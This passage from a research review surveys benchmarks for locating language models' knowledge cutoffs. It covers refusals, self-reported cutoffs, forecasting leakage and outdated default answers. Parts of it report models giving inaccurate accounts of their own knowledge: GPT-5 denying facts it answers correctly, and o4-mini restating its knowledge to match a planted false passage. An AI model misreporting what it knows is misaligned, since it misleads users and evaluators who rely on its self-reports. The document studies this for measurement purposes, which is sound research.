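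Leaderboard scores dip in March 2023 even for models with no changepoint there, which is some evidence that the questions for that month were harder. Gemini 2.0 Flash falls from 1.61 in February to 1.11 in March and is back at 1.54 by May. Claude Opus 4.5 falls from 1.71 to 1.11 and also recovers to 1.54. With about 30 questions a month, a few obscure stories could cause a dip like this. If a model's scores are already drifting downward, PELT may well place the changepoint in such a month.

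Scores stay lower after the dip, which one hard month can't explain. Claude Sonnet 4's average score is 24 percent lower for May to December 2023, after the dip, than for 2022. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which comes from another company and has no changepoint until June 2024, falls by 14 percent, more than half as much. GPT-5 falls by only 3 percent, so the later questions are answerable, but they seem to concern events that were covered less in the training text and that only the strongest models retained. The team may have happened to select more obscure stories from 2023, or developers may have been able to collect less text from after that point, and these scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

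Pęzik and colleagues may still be right that Sonnet 4 received extra data late in training. Its monthly score rises from 0.54 in April 2024 to 1.21 in November, whereas scores usually taper before a cutoff, and an added batch of recent text would produce such a rise. The changepoint in February 2023 adds little to this evidence.

Grok-4's two changepoints are six weeks apart and fall on a steep slope from October 2024 to January 2025, which PELT has represented as two steps.

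### Guesses, grading mistakes and refusals

A model can answer some questions correctly by guessing. If the question is which of two players won a tennis semifinal, a model with no information is right half the time. The grader can also be too lenient. Pęzik and colleagues warn that it might give a high score to the reply that George Foreman is still alive, when the question asked for the date of his death in March 2025.

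They estimated the size of these errors with PLLuM, a model based on Mistral Small that tends to answer instead of declining. On 252 questions about events after its cutoff, 7.9 percent of its answers earned full marks and 10.7 percent earned one point, for an average of about 0.27. Strong models score far higher, from 1 to 1.7, for periods they know. The error is more serious for a weak model such as Gemma 3 4B, which averages only 0.36 before its changepoint and 0.14 after it, so guesses may account for a good part of what the test detects.

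The date in a prompt adds a little more noise. Zahran and colleagues ran six models on four standard benchmarks and changed only the date inserted by the template. Switching between two plausible dates from 2024 to 2026 typically changed whether the model was right on 6.6 percent of the items. These changes mostly cancelled out, and total accuracy moved by about two percentage points. Noise of this size should affect a single month's score on news questions more than an average over a year.

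Refusals are a bigger problem because they can shift the measured cutoff. If post-training has taught a model to decline questions about anything after a certain date, its score will collapse at that date regardless of what pretraining covered, and PELT will place the cutoff there. If the model's self-reported cutoff came from the same post-training, the reported and measured cutoffs would agree regardless of what the model knows.

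GPT-4o may know about more recent events than its answers suggest. Its published, self-reported and measured cutoffs are all October 2023, the closest agreement in the comparison. Its score falls from 0.97 in October to 0.07 in November, and it refuses 99 percent of questions after the changepoint. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked the same version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a system prompt giving its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered November 15. They caution that in October newspapers were already discussing a November visit, so the model could have guessed the day. This one example doesn't establish that GPT-4o knows about events after October, but it does show that the refusal depended on what the model was told about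 its cutoff.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is harder to interpret. Google's published cutoff is January 2025, but the model reports July 2024. Its score drops from 0.57 in June 2024 to 0 in July, and it refuses 99 percent of questions from July onward. Gemini 3 Pro, which has the same published cutoff, scores 1.57 on questions from November 2024, so 2.5 Flash may also have learned about the second half of 2024 but decline to answer because it treats July as its cutoff. However, the score of the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has a published cutoff of June 2024, also falls sharply in July, so the two Flash models may instead share most of their news data. Asking 2.5 Flash the same questions with "I don't know" ruled out would help to decide between these explanations.

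The refusal counts at least show for which models refusals could be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. After the last changepoint, the refusal rate ranges from 13 percent for Gemma 3 4B to 99 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wrong answers, which Gemma mostly gives, show that a model lacks the knowledge, while refusals are much weaker evidence of that.

### Other tests of the same kind

Several newer tests deal with refusals by offering a fixed set of answers. For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,000 multiple-choice questions about Chinese and American financial news, 200 for every month from January 2023 to September 2026. The model must pick one of four options, and a separate version allows it to abstain. They fit the results with a high level, a straight decline and a low level, instead of PELT's flat steps, so a gradual loss of knowledge has a start and an end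 date.

In FinCutBench, Li and colleagues also estimate how uncertain each date is. They repeat the procedure on 1,000 resampled sets of questions and report the range that contains the middle 90 percent of the resulting dates. They call a result tight only if that range spans six months or less. LLMLagBench gives no such range, and many of the gaps in its comparison are shorter than six months. Li and colleagues also compare different models' answers to the same questions to see whether some months are harder than others, which is the check needed for the February 2023 changepoints.

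Qian and colleagues also use forced-choice questions, which cover monthly economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. They place the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy stays above the midpoint between chance and its accuracy for 2015 to 2020. For GPT-5, this is the third quarter of 2024, which is consistent with the published cutoff of September 2024. It is also consistent with LLMLagBench, where the model's scores drop between June and October of that year.

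In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models a date and asked what happened next in the market, 20 times for each month. Jia defines a model's cutoff as the last month for which it recalls an outcome in more than a tenth of the attempts. These cutoffs are up to eight months earlier than the developers' dates. Three small models recalled outcomes no better than chance, so Jia left their cutoffs undefined. CutoffBench, a web tool that Jia credits to Spohn (2025), uses sports results and financial data. According to Pęzik and colleagues, it marks answers only as right or wrong and looks for a single threshold, so it would not detect two separate drops in a model's accuracy.

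Test results differ widely for Meta's 70B models, which all have a published cutoff of December 2023. Qian and colleagues find that Llama 3.3 falls to chance after the second quarter of 2021. In LLMLagBench, the last changepoint for both Llama 3.1 and 3.3 is in September 2023. Jia finds that Llama 3.1's recall stops exactly at the published cutoff. Much of the difference comes from the material tested, since an exchange rate for one month appears in far fewer texts than a major news story. The exact match in Jia's test may instead come from the standard Llama prompt, which states that the model's knowledge ends in December 2023. The test measures whether a model offers an outcome as well as whether the outcome is right, so the prompt could affect the result by making the model less willing to answer about later events.

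The August 2026 copy of the LLMLagBench leaderboard adds GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Large. These models know much more about recent news than most of the original 35, but the published cutoff still tends to overstate how recent their knowledge is. Opus 4.5 is listed with a cutoff of August 2025, but its scores fall from 1.50 for news from December 2024 to 1.09 for January 2025 and 0.62 for February. They reach 0.14 by May, the month Anthropic gives as the end of the model's reliable knowledge. The leaderboard has no self-reported cutoffs for these four models, so the finding that models report early dates comes only from models released up to August 2025.

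## What models say they know, fact by fact

When a model answers "I don't know", it makes a claim about its own knowledge, as it does when it reports a cutoff, but about a single fact. Researchers can check each claim by asking the same model for the fact. Qian and colleagues did this with dated financial facts. GPT-5 correctly answered questions about most of the facts it said it did not know, while Llama 3.3 70B claimed to know many facts that it got wrong. This matters most to people who test language models as forecasters, because a model that denies knowing an outcome may still use it.

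### How the test pairs an answer with a claim

The FinDendro benchmark contains 2,226 American facts dated from January 1999 to September 2026. They include 1,353 monthly economic figures such as inflation and the oil price, 540 month-end share prices of large companies, and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. For a figure or share price, the model chooses among four values spaced about one typical monthly change apart. For the Federal Reserve's rate, it chooses among raised, lowered and unchanged. Each fact appears in four separate prompts, and the model answers each with a single letter.

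| Task | Wording for one fact | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Value | "What was U.S. headline CPI inflation in June 2023?" | 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2%, 2.8% |
| Value and claim (recall) | Recall the value from memory, or select "I do not know" | Each value twice, once as known and once as a guess |
| Value and claim (predict) | "Predict U.S. headline CPI inflation in June 2023." | Each value twice, once as already known and once as a prediction |
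| Dated prediction | The same request, after an instruction to assume that today is May 31, 2023 | As in the row above |

The value task measures what a model knows, and the recall wording measures what it says it knows.

A model can answer many of these questions without remembering anything. Unemployment, for example, seldom moves much in a month, and repeating the previous month's value gives the right option for 47 percent of the numerical facts. Qian and colleagues drop those facts from the knowledge score, which leaves 1,340 facts, made up of 1,007 numbers and the 333 interest-rate outcomes. Because the Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78 percent of months, Qian and colleagues average accuracy across the three possible outcomes, so a model that always answers "unchanged" scores one third on those questions. Random answers would score about 0.27 overall.

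### Which models under-report and which over-claim

| Model | Knows | Says it knows | Right when it claims to know | Right when it denies knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

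Qian and colleagues conclude that GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o considerably understate what they know, that Llama slightly overstates it, and that the two small Qwen models heavily overstate it. But the two columns aren't directly comparable, because "knows" covers the 1,340 controlled facts and "says" covers all 2,226. Some of the correct answers are also lucky guesses, which inflates the "knows" column.

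Other figures in the paper allow a rough correction for both. For GPT-5, 1,109 of the 1,340 controlled facts date from before the point where its knowledge ends. It denied knowing 46 percent of those and all of the remaining 231. That makes about 740 denials and 600 claims, so on these facts it claimed to know 45 percent, not 38. It was right about roughly 570 of the 600 facts it claimed to know and 450 of the 740 it denied knowing. Random guessing would have gotten only 200 of the 740 right. If the model either knows an answer or picks at random, it must have known roughly 345 of the facts it denied knowing.

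The same arithmetic for the four larger models gives the following estimates.

| Model | Known, after allowing for guesses | Claimed, on the same facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 52% |

After the correction, GPT-5 still understates its knowledge by a wide margin, and Llama's slight overstatement becomes a large one. DeepSeek's and GPT-4o's claims roughly match their knowledge. The correction is crude, since a model with partial knowledge might rule out two options and guess between the others. Even so, "frontier models know more than they say" safely describes only GPT-5 among these four.

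A model can also claim to know the right number of facts but be wrong about which ones it knows. DeepSeek is right about 65 percent of the facts it claims to know and 48 percent of those it says it doesn't, so its claims are a weak guide to which answers to trust. GPT-4o's claims are much more useful, because it is right about 83 percent of the facts it claims to know and 34 percent of those it says it doesn't.

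GPT-5 gets 75 percent correct on facts from before its knowledge ends that it denies knowing. On facts from after that point, it gets 33 percent correct, which is better than chance, perhaps because it extends a trend. Guessing should help about equally in both periods, so most of the difference must come from memory.

### Recognizing a value and recalling it

GPT-5 denies knowledge mostly when asked about share prices. It picks the right price 59 percent of the time but claims to know it only 5 percent of the time. Asked for Intel's closing price in January 2021, it answered that it did not know but correctly selected 55.51 as its guess. For Federal Reserve decisions, the four larger models' claims match their knowledge much more closely.

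One explanation is that GPT-5 can recognize 55.51 in a list of four but could not have produced it unaided, much as people recognize names they can't recall. If so, "I do not know this value" fairly describes what the model can recall, and the multiple-choice format makes that statement look less truthful than it is.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o, but not GPT-5, for the numbers without giving it answer options. For the 405 months from January 1990 to September 2023, its figures were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for the unemployment rate and 0.04 for inflation. Its accuracy varied more for individual share prices, with month-end prices off by 0.4 percent for Meta and 36 percent for Apple.

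So a model can produce many exact figures without being shown them, and recognition alone probably doesn't explain everything GPT-5 got right. Free recall is also stronger evidence when it succeeds, because a model is very unlikely to guess the unemployment rate to a tenth of a point month after month. A failure shows much less, since a different cue might bring out the answer. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that any such test therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model has stored.

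Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked for "a precise answer" and a confidence score, and GPT-4o nearly always gave a price for dates before its cutoff. FinDendro, by contrast, gives the model a way to deny knowledge, and GPT-4o said it knew none of the share prices. It picked the right price only 33 percent of the time, so most of those denials were probably accurate. The two tests covered different companies and months, but GPT-4o's willingness to state a price evidently depends on how the prompt asks for it.

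### Whether "I don't know" reports ignorance

Rewording the question changes how often some models claim to know a fact, which it would not do much if the claims simply reflected what the model had stored. GPT-4o claims to know 20 percent of facts under the recall wording and 33 percent under the predict wording, and Llama's figure rises from 48 to 63 percent. These increases are odd, because "predict" suggests that the outcome is still unknown. GPT-5's figure barely changes with the wording, from 38 to 39 percent, but it drops to 1 percent when the model is given an assumed date, while its accuracy hardly changes.

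Merely offering a model an "I don't know" option can also lead it to deny knowing an answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models true-or-false logic problems, then added "Unknown" as a third choice. The models chose it 34.5 percent of the time, and accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it would use the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

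When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option, the models solved about 66 percent of the problems they had abstained on. Guessing at random would solve 50 percent, so the models could answer about a third of these problems. Yet they had described at least 94.6 percent of them as objectively unanswerable.

This effect probably explains little of GPT-5's behavior in FinDendro. Ling and colleagues found that the extra choice attracted less than 8 percent of answers on ordinary four-option questions, many of them factual, whereas GPT-5 denied knowing more than half of the controlled facts. But the effect grows with difficulty, and the models found most of the four-option questions easy, so it may explain some of GPT-5's denials.

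A model might also follow a rule about dates, claiming to know facts up to a certain month and denying that it knows later ones. GPT-5 is 34 percentage points more accurate on facts it claims to know than on facts it says it doesn't know. When Qian and colleagues compare only facts from the same period, the difference shrinks to 18 points. So about half of the original difference comes from the dates of the facts, and the rest reflects some ability to tell known facts from unknown ones within a period.

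Llama is the best case for testing whether a model applies a cutoff date or checks its memory when it claims to know a fact, because its knowledge of these figures ends long before its published cutoff. It keeps claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy falls to chance. Those claims end in the first quarter of 2023, which is closer to the December 2023 cutoff it reports. A model that was checking its memory should have stopped much sooner. DeepSeek's claims run into the last quarter of 2024, past the July 2024 cutoff it gives when asked. This conflict between its statements is only a quarter or two, close to the smallest gap the method can detect.

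GPT-4o doesn't follow a single date rule either. Paleka and colleagues found that changing the cutoff stated in its prompt was enough to turn its denial of the Biden–Xi meeting into a correct answer, which suggests a rule. But its refusals also varied by type of fact when Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked it about 17 months from October 2023 onward, after its training data ends. It refused to give Meta's share price for 12 of those months, having refused for none of the 137 earlier ones, but it gave an unemployment rate for all 17. Those rates were off by 0.26 percentage points on average, about nine times the average error for earlier months. It may have answered every time because unemployment changes slowly, so an old figure is likely to be close.

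### News events, and passages about later ones

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tests what a model knows with questions about events, rather than asking the model what it knows. It uses 3,629 English questions about notable events, 1,827 from January 2020 to April 2024 and 1,802 from November 2024 to April 2026. The earlier events came before the published cutoffs of the five models tested on them, and the later events came after the cutoffs of all six models in the study. In a no-context probe, each model must answer from its own knowledge or abstain. A question counts as known to a model only if that model answers it correctly.

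The five models correctly answered between 41 percent (DeepSeek-V3) and 78 percent (GPT-5.1) of the earlier items. On the later ones, the six models were right 1.3 to 10 percent of the time, and a correct answer doesn't require late training data. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini correctly gave October 14, 2025, as the day Microsoft ended support for Windows 10, a date Microsoft had announced years earlier. It also correctly answered that the Boko Haram insurgency had lasted 17 years by April 2026, which can be calculated from the year the insurgency began.

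Lai and Huang then show the model a short news-style passage that supports the right answer, supports a planted wrong answer, or leaves the question open. In the baseline prompt, they tell the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge and to give the answer it believes.

| Model | True passage, earlier events: correct | True passage, later events: correct | False passage, earlier events: adopted | False passage, later events: adopted |
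|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 83% | 80% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 83% | 82% | 81% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84% | 87% | 82% | 94% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92% | 87% | 43% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 86% | 86% | 34% | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | 72% | not tested | 72% |

The models use true passages about later events roughly as well as those about earlier ones. Gemini 3, by contrast, took real news from 2026 for satire or a simulation. Lai and Huang didn't test a Gemini model, and they scored only final answers, which were usually reasonable in Gemini's case too. Still, their results give no evidence that models in general reject news because it comes from after their cutoff. Models may instead accept what they are given too readily, since GPT-5.1 adopted 92 percent of the planted answers about later events.

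When Lai and Huang told the models to verify the passage first and treat it as the primary source, the models withheld correct answers more often. With true passages, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 87 to 78 percent for later events and from 92 to 62 percent for earlier ones, so unfamiliar dates don't explain the drop.

The false passages also provide an indirect check on the no-context probe. If a model has no information about an item, a false passage should mislead it as easily about an event from 2022 as about one from 2026. This holds to within a few percentage points for DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick. But o4-mini adopted the planted answer on only 54 percent of the earlier items it had failed in the probe, against 81 percent of all later items. For GPT-5.1 the figures are 76 and 92 percent. Although the earlier and later questions differ in topic and difficulty, and the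 probe took only one answer per question, the most likely explanation is that these two models had retained some information about events they failed or declined to name, much as GPT-5 did with share prices.

Lai and Huang also retested o4-mini on 31 questions about later events. It had answered them correctly on its own but incorrectly after reading a false passage under the verification prompt. This time they asked it to state what it knew before comparing that with the passage. It gave the false answer in 27 cases and never mentioned its earlier correct one, so its account of its own knowledge had changed to fit the passage.

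### When a forecast is a memory

To backtest a forecasting method, a tester picks a past date, asks for predictions of what came next, and scores them against what happened. But a language model may already have learned the outcome in training. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts (2025)* gives the example of a July 2020 headline about a government loan to Kodak. Later text covers both the loan and the jump in the share price, so a model trained on that text is likely to be recalling the jump when it "predicts" that the shares will rise.

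GPT-5's answer about Intel shows how this could go unnoticed. When Qian and colleagues told the model to answer as of December 31, 2020, it gave 55.51 and labeled it a prediction of an unknown outcome. In a backtest, that would count as a perfect forecast of the next month's closing price.

A tester might try to clean the data by keeping only the facts a model says it doesn't know. For GPT-5, this keeps 46 percent of the facts from before its knowledge ends, but GPT-5 still gets 75 percent of those right, compared with 33 percent of later facts. The filter works much better for GPT-4o, which gets 37 percent of the earlier facts and 32 percent of the later ones right, and for Llama, which gets 31 and 27 percent. However, Llama claims to know so many facts that only 22 percent remain. The filter works worst on GPT-5, the most knowledgeable of the four models and the one a forecaster would most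 want to use.

Even when a model honestly says it doesn't know how an event turned out, a vague memory of the outcome can make its forecast much more accurate. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Suppose a model with no memory of an event would give it a 40 percent chance, and the event happens. Its score is 0.6², or 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70 percent, the score becomes 0.3², or 0.09. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that moving a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the outcome removes 1 − (1 − *w*)² of the squared error. Moving it halfway therefore removes three quarters of the error, and moving it 30 percent of the way removes about half.

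The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores before and after its cutoff, assuming that only leaked answers would raise the earlier scores. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's documented cutoff. Four of the five still scored significantly higher on the older questions. The models couldn't have memorized the answers, but their background knowledge was more current for events close to the cutoff, so the check can't distinguish this legitimate advantage from leakage.

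Zhang and Stadie prove that more data from the same backtest cannot solve the problem. A tester needs an outside reference, such as a related model with an earlier cutoff, or a reliable cutoff date at which to look for a sudden drop in performance. The drop will be smaller if the model's knowledge tapers off.

### The release date as a limit

Paleka and colleagues argue that testers rely too heavily on published cutoffs. Developers publish them to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee that a test set is valid. A cutoff may also cover only the pretraining data, while user feedback collected later adds a little information about more recent events.

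Their remedy is to test only on events after the model's release, since later outcomes can't be in its weights. A system prompt can still leak them. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported Claude prompt that mentioned semiconductor export restrictions from 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. The remedy also works only if the developer doesn't update the weights under the same name. Most developers give each version its own label, and anyone can check whether the weights have changed if they are downloadable.

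The main drawback is the time it takes. For Claude Fable 5.1, a tester in early December 2026 has about three months of events to use. Paleka and colleagues suggest a buffer of a few months after the published cutoff as a quicker alternative, but Fable 5.1 came out so soon after its cutoff that a three-month buffer would save no time. A short window leaves few questions, makes the scores noisy and excludes long-range forecasts. If developers began updating models continuously, there might be no window at all.

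The release date also doesn't fix a badly chosen question. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in 2025 reusing a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model that knows it is 2025 and that the tester already has the answer can rule out "yes" without knowing anything about her health, so its correct belief about the year leaks the answer.

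Qian and colleagues prefer to measure where a model's knowledge ends and start the backtest after that, with a margin. This can give a longer window, but it is risky for a model like Llama 3.3, whose knowledge of news runs about two years past its knowledge of financial figures. A backtest covering 2022 would pass the FinDendro check even though the model had been trained on text about much of what happened that year.

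Jia therefore measures the boundary separately for each model, on the same task as the backtest. In one test, models had to date snapshots of economic data with the dates removed. One model dated 11 of 16 "post-cutoff" snapshots correctly, but nine of the 17 months in that window were still within its measured memory. On the months that were new to it, it got three out of eight. The sample is small, but it shows how using one calendar window for every model can make recall look like inference. Jia also requires testers to switch off web search, which some newer models use by default.

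Researchers can avoid the problem by training a model only on text from before a fixed date, but so far these models are too small to help much. Qian and colleagues tested versions of TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT with cutoffs from 2014 to 2022. Because the models handled the multiple-choice format poorly, the team scored the option to which each model assigned the highest probability. All of the models scored between 25 and 30 percent on facts from both before and after their cutoffs, because they had learned too few of these facts for a boundary to show.

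Such models are useful for measuring hindsight. *DatedGPT (2026)* compares how well two versions of a model predict share returns from the same headlines, one trained only on text up to the previous year and the other on text up to 2024. If the later version's scores predict returns better, that is a sign of hindsight. Hindsight inflated predictive performance in this comparison, though not for ChronoGPT, which predicted poorly in any case.

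The cleanest test is still to ask about events that haven't happened yet, because testers don't have to trust a published cutoff or a model's claim of ignorance. However, a forecast about next year takes a year to score. *OracleProto (2026)* describes two benchmarks, ForecastBench and FutureX, that continually collect questions about future events. It also describes BTF, which replays past questions against saved copies of the web and drops old questions as models' cutoffs advance.

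## Questions whose answers have changed: which year's facts a model gives

A tester can also leave the date out of the question. "Which team won the UEFA Europa League?" has a new answer almost every year, so a model's reply shows which year's facts it uses when nobody specifies one. With thousands of such questions, a tester can score the same replies against the true answers for 2000, then 2001, and so on, to find the year that fits best. If a model answers with the latest facts it has, the best-fitting year in this default-year test should be at or just before its cutoff.

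Llama 2's training data ends in September 2022, but its answers fit the facts of 2019 best, according to *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024), the first large study of this kind. The researchers could also move the model's answers toward 2022 without giving it the newer facts. Much of the newer knowledge was apparently already in the weights, but the model tended to give older answers instead.

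### Llama 2 and the facts of 2019

Zhao and colleagues built their dataset, TAQA, from Wikipedia tables that list something by date, such as champions or office-holders. GPT-4 wrote questions about the tables without naming a year, and the team took the answers from the table columns. They kept 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. In a hand check of 200 questions, 185 were sound.

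The score is F1, which measures how many words a reply shares with the correct answer, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022 and 19.8 against those for 2021, and it scored highest against those for 2019. When Zhao and colleagues scored each reply against the year whose answer it matched best, the model got 55.9. So nearly half of what it got wrong about 2022 was right for some other year. That share is a little too high, because the average test question has about 17 different answers and a guess that names any famous club may match one of them.

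A second score gives partial credit for outdated answers. It compares the reply with the correct answer for each year, multiplies each F1 by 0.8 for every year separating that answer from the target year, and keeps the highest result. If the target is 2022, when Eintracht Frankfurt won the Europa League, the answer "Chelsea", the 2019 winner, scores 0.8³, or about 0.51. "Sevilla" scores 0.8 because Sevilla won in 2023 and the formula counts years in both directions, even though Llama 2 can't have known the 2023 result.

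Llama 2 scores 17.2 for 2022 with no credit for outdated answers, 55.9 with full credit for them, and 34.1 with credit that decays with distance from the target year. The decayed credit adds 16.9 points, or 44 percent of the 38.7 that full credit would add. An answer three years from the target keeps 51 percent of its credit and one four years away keeps 41 percent, so the typical outdated answer was roughly three to four years off.

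Llama 2's answers were scattered over many years, and 2019 was only the best fit, so the peak there doesn't mean that the model assumed the year was 2019. Some of the questions are also ambiguous, since any past winner is a literally correct answer to "Which team won?" A model that gave the answer that appeared most often in its training data would also show a peak, without assuming any year. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined 2.7 million dated facts collected from GPT-4.1, whose published cutoff is June 2024, and found that the most common year was 2020. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tried to infer which year a model treats as current from two sets of factual questions, and neither gave a clean result.

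### Three ways to move the answers toward 2022

Zhao and colleagues' simplest remedy was a prompt that began with five sample questions and their correct 2022 answers, and added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the question being asked.

They also fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions paired with their 2022 answers. Neither the training questions nor the test questions mentioned a year, so the model could improve only by changing which facts it gave by default.

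The third method, adaptive fine-tuning, allowed for gaps in the model's knowledge. For each training question, the team started at 2022 and worked backward until they found a year whose answer the model could produce. They then trained it to name that year and give that answer. They wanted the model to give its latest available fact instead of inventing a newer one.

| Llama 2 70B | Score for 2022 | Decayed score for 2022 | Score for best-fitting year |
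|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.2 | 34.1 | 55.9 |
| Prompt with year and examples | 27.4 | 40.3 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 27.9 | 40.7 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 40.0 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning to 2022 raised the score for that year by 62 percent, but only by 10.7 points out of 100. Tülu 2 70B, which Ai2 made from Llama 2 with ordinary assistant training, showed no such gain, scoring 16.2 for 2022, slightly below Llama 2 itself.

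### Why the newer facts were probably there already

The prompt's effect is the best evidence that Llama 2 had stored the newer facts. The prompt produced almost the whole gain without changing the weights, and its five examples can't contain the answers to 9,000 other questions. The examples worked even without the year, as the model scored 27.6 when Zhao and colleagues removed every mention of 2022 but kept the five up-to-date answers. A few clues, such as an example that named Lewis Hamilton and George Russell as the Mercedes drivers, were enough to shift the rest of its answers.

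Guessing from the date probably explains little of the gain. A model can use a date to work out the edition number of an annual event, for instance, but the team had removed nine tenths of the questions with numerical or very common answers.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the team had to show that it wasn't teaching the model new facts. They chose training questions that Llama 2 already answered correctly for 2022 in at least some of ten attempts, and they never drew training and test questions from the same Wikipedia page. If the model were memorizing, it should have improved most on test questions that resembled the training questions, but it didn't.

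They also trained a copy on TAQA questions with answers from random years. This copy learned the same question format but didn't shift toward recent facts, so learning the format can't explain the improvement. Another copy trained on Natural Questions, an older set of questions and answers, shifted toward facts from 2017.

The smaller 13B model scored 20.5 after training on 5,000 questions it could already partly answer, and 19.8 after training on the full set. Zhao and colleagues also argue that the extra questions should have helped if the training were adding facts, but a difference of 0.7 points is weak support. *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025) offers better evidence, because it reports results similar to fine-tuning on Llama 2 by changing the model's internal activations while it answers, without any retraining.

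Even after fine-tuning to 2022, Llama 2 still gave many outdated answers, scoring 27.9 for that year and 55.4 for the best-fitting year. The team also fine-tuned copies to 2010, 2015, 2019, 2021 and 2023, and of all the copies, the one for 2019 scored highest on its own target year. Llama 2 therefore seems to have had less knowledge of 2022 than of 2019, and to have been less likely to use the knowledge of 2022 it did have.

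### Outdated answers and missing ones

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tried to measure how often a model has learned the newer fact but ranks the older one higher. They collected 8,746 changes of office-holder from 2010 to 2024 among heads of state and government, chief executives, coaches and chairpersons. For each change, they compared the probabilities that four small pretrained models assigned to the old and new names, with and without a date in the question.

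Without a date, the models ranked the old name above the new one in 53 to 54 percent of cases. This is close to chance, which suggests that for many of these posts the models had learned little about either person. The team then kept only the changes for which a model gave the new name a reasonable probability once the question included a date. Of those, just 4 to 10 percent were true conflicts, in which the model ranked the old name higher without a date and the new name higher with one. A short date prefix recovered the new name in 61 to 81 percent of these conflicts.

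So for most office-holders in this set, the models did not contain a newer fact that a better prompt could have retrieved. Conflicts were most common for heads of state, at up to 23.5 percent for one model. This makes sense, because much has been written about a well-known president, and the successor is also famous enough for the model to have learned the name. TAQA shows the same tendency, with popular questions gaining the most from fine-tuning.

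Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, sorted the wrong answers themselves. They asked six open models who held a post, or owned a company, in a given year. When the correct answer was someone who had taken over after the model's cutoff, a wrong answer could be one of three things:

| What the model answered | Example from Llama 2 | Total for six models |
|---|---|---|
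| The holder at the model's cutoff | Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 | 396 |
| Someone already replaced before the cutoff | Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 | 454 |
| Someone who never held the post | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 | 2,139 |

No model could have learned the right name in these cases. Naming Wolf means the model was up to date when its training ended, while naming Tuchel means it was already behind. More than half of the outdated answers were of the second kind. But 72 percent of all the errors were names that had never been right, with a range from 52 percent for Gemma 2 9B to 86 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B. These are small models, and larger ones should give fewer such names.

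A user can't easily tell these errors from correct answers. The models' confidence was lower on average for answers that named someone already replaced than for correct answers, but 31 percent of those outdated answers had higher confidence than the median correct answer.

### Current models and Vietnam's new provinces

No published study appears to have repeated Zhao and colleagues' year-by-year test on a leading model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown which year's facts GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5 would match best. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2026) reused TAQA, but it tested three small models and scored their replies against answers the models had generated themselves.

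The closest substitute covers a single event. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished its districts, which changed nearly everyone's correct address. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models, in Vietnamese, which province a given ward (the smallest administrative unit) belongs to. They counted a model as knowing about the reform if, when the question mentioned the reorganization, it named only the new province for at least half of the affected wards. At least 20 models met this threshold.

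Fourteen of these 20 named only the new province for at most 11 percent of the same wards when the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date. Adding just "as of" and a recent month brought six of the 20 models to 100 percent. A date doesn't indicate that anything has changed, so those models must have already learned the new map and used the old one by default, much as Llama 2 did with older sports results.

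The 11 percent figure makes some models look more outdated than they are. Claude Fable 5.1 gave only the new province in 2 percent of its answers, but it mentioned the new province in 86 percent, usually in a note after the old one. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gave only the new province for about half of the wards.

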